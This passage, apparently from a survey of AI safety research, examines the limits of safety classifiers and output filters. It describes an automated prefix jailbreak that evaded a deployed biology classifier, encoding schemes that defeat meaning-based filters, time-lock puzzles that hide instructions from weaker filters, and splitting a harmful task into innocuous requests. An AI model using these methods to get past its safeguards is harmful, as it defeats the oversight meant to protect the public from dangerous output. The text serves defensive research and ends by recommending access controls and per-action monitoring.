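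A strong attack does not have to be deep, though. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack, searches for a prefix that gets a question past the classifiers without changing the question. It evaded Anthropic's deployed biology classifier on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful prompts, and each of the three protected models lost less than 5% in accuracy. Prefixes that were better at evading the classifier did not reduce accuracy further. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making the answers worse.

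### Limits on filtering by meaning

Some theoretical results apply to filters regardless of the defender's budget. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers a filter that reads only a model's outputs and judges them by meaning. If the filter permits some texts and forbids others, an attacker could pair a group of forbidden texts with an equally large group of permitted ones and use the pairing as a code. The model outputs a permitted text, and the attacker looks up its forbidden partner. The filter has no information about which code the attacker is using, so any permitted text might carry forbidden content. A filter that must stop forbidden content in every possible code therefore has to block everything or, if nothing is forbidden, permit everything.

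The result holds only if the model can apply the code correctly, which becomes more realistic as models improve and gain tools for running programs. It does not cover filters that also read the prompt, in which the attacker may have to explain the code. This is a theoretical reason to prefer filters that read the prompt and answer together, as Anthropic's newer classifiers do.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that, for a model that can produce any finite text, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide whether any given text is forbidden. No such algorithm exists for rules about what a program will do when it runs. A filter that blocks every program breaking such a rule must also block infinitely many that obey it. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) has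 a similar result for AI agents that run programs, and also proves that no finite blacklist can cover all the dangerous programs.

Amer and colleagues point out that a filter can make infinitely many errors and still have a very low average error rate, so these theorems do not show that filters make many errors in practice. If outputs have a maximum length and the list of forbidden texts is fixed, a perfect filter exists in principle, because it could store the list. Glukhov and colleagues reach a different result for texts of limited length because their rule depends on what the recipient can decode.

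A filter can also fail because it has less computing power than the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a known amount of computation to open. A harmful instruction inside such a puzzle looks like harmless text to any filter without enough computation to open it, while a model with more computation can open it and follow the instruction. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and constructs a special model that behaves this way, so it does not show that existing models do. It still identifies a risk in screening a powerful model with a filter that uses much less computation. The theorem covers only filters without access to the model's internals, so it does not apply to a probe that reads the model's activations.

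An attacker who splits a task into parts, as some testers of Fable 5.1 did, doesn't need to encode anything. Glukhov and colleagues described this tactic in 2023, using the parts of a malicious program as their example. In the extreme case, a filter that permits only two different outputs can leak any text, because the attacker can ask for one binary digit at a time. At eight digits per character, a page of 3,000 characters would take about 24,000 requests, which account-level monitoring should detect. Splitting a task into a few useful parts is much harder to detect, but the attacker has to know how the parts fit together.

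This kind of attack restores the ambiguity of the vision theorems. A harmful user and a harmless one can send exactly the same request for one part of a program, and a defence that sees only that request must treat them alike. If it refuses with probability a, then

share of harmful users answered = 1 − a

share of harmless users refused = a

and the two errors always add up to 1, just as the accuracies under the two attacks did in the proof of Theorem 1. Better training cannot change this sum, because the text contains nothing that separates the two users. The defender needs information from outside the request, so Glukhov and colleagues recommend methods from computer security, including access controls and user monitoring. For agents that run programs, Amer and colleagues suggest checking each action as it happens, because a monitor that sees and can stop every action is able to enforce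 a ban on specific harmful ones exactly.
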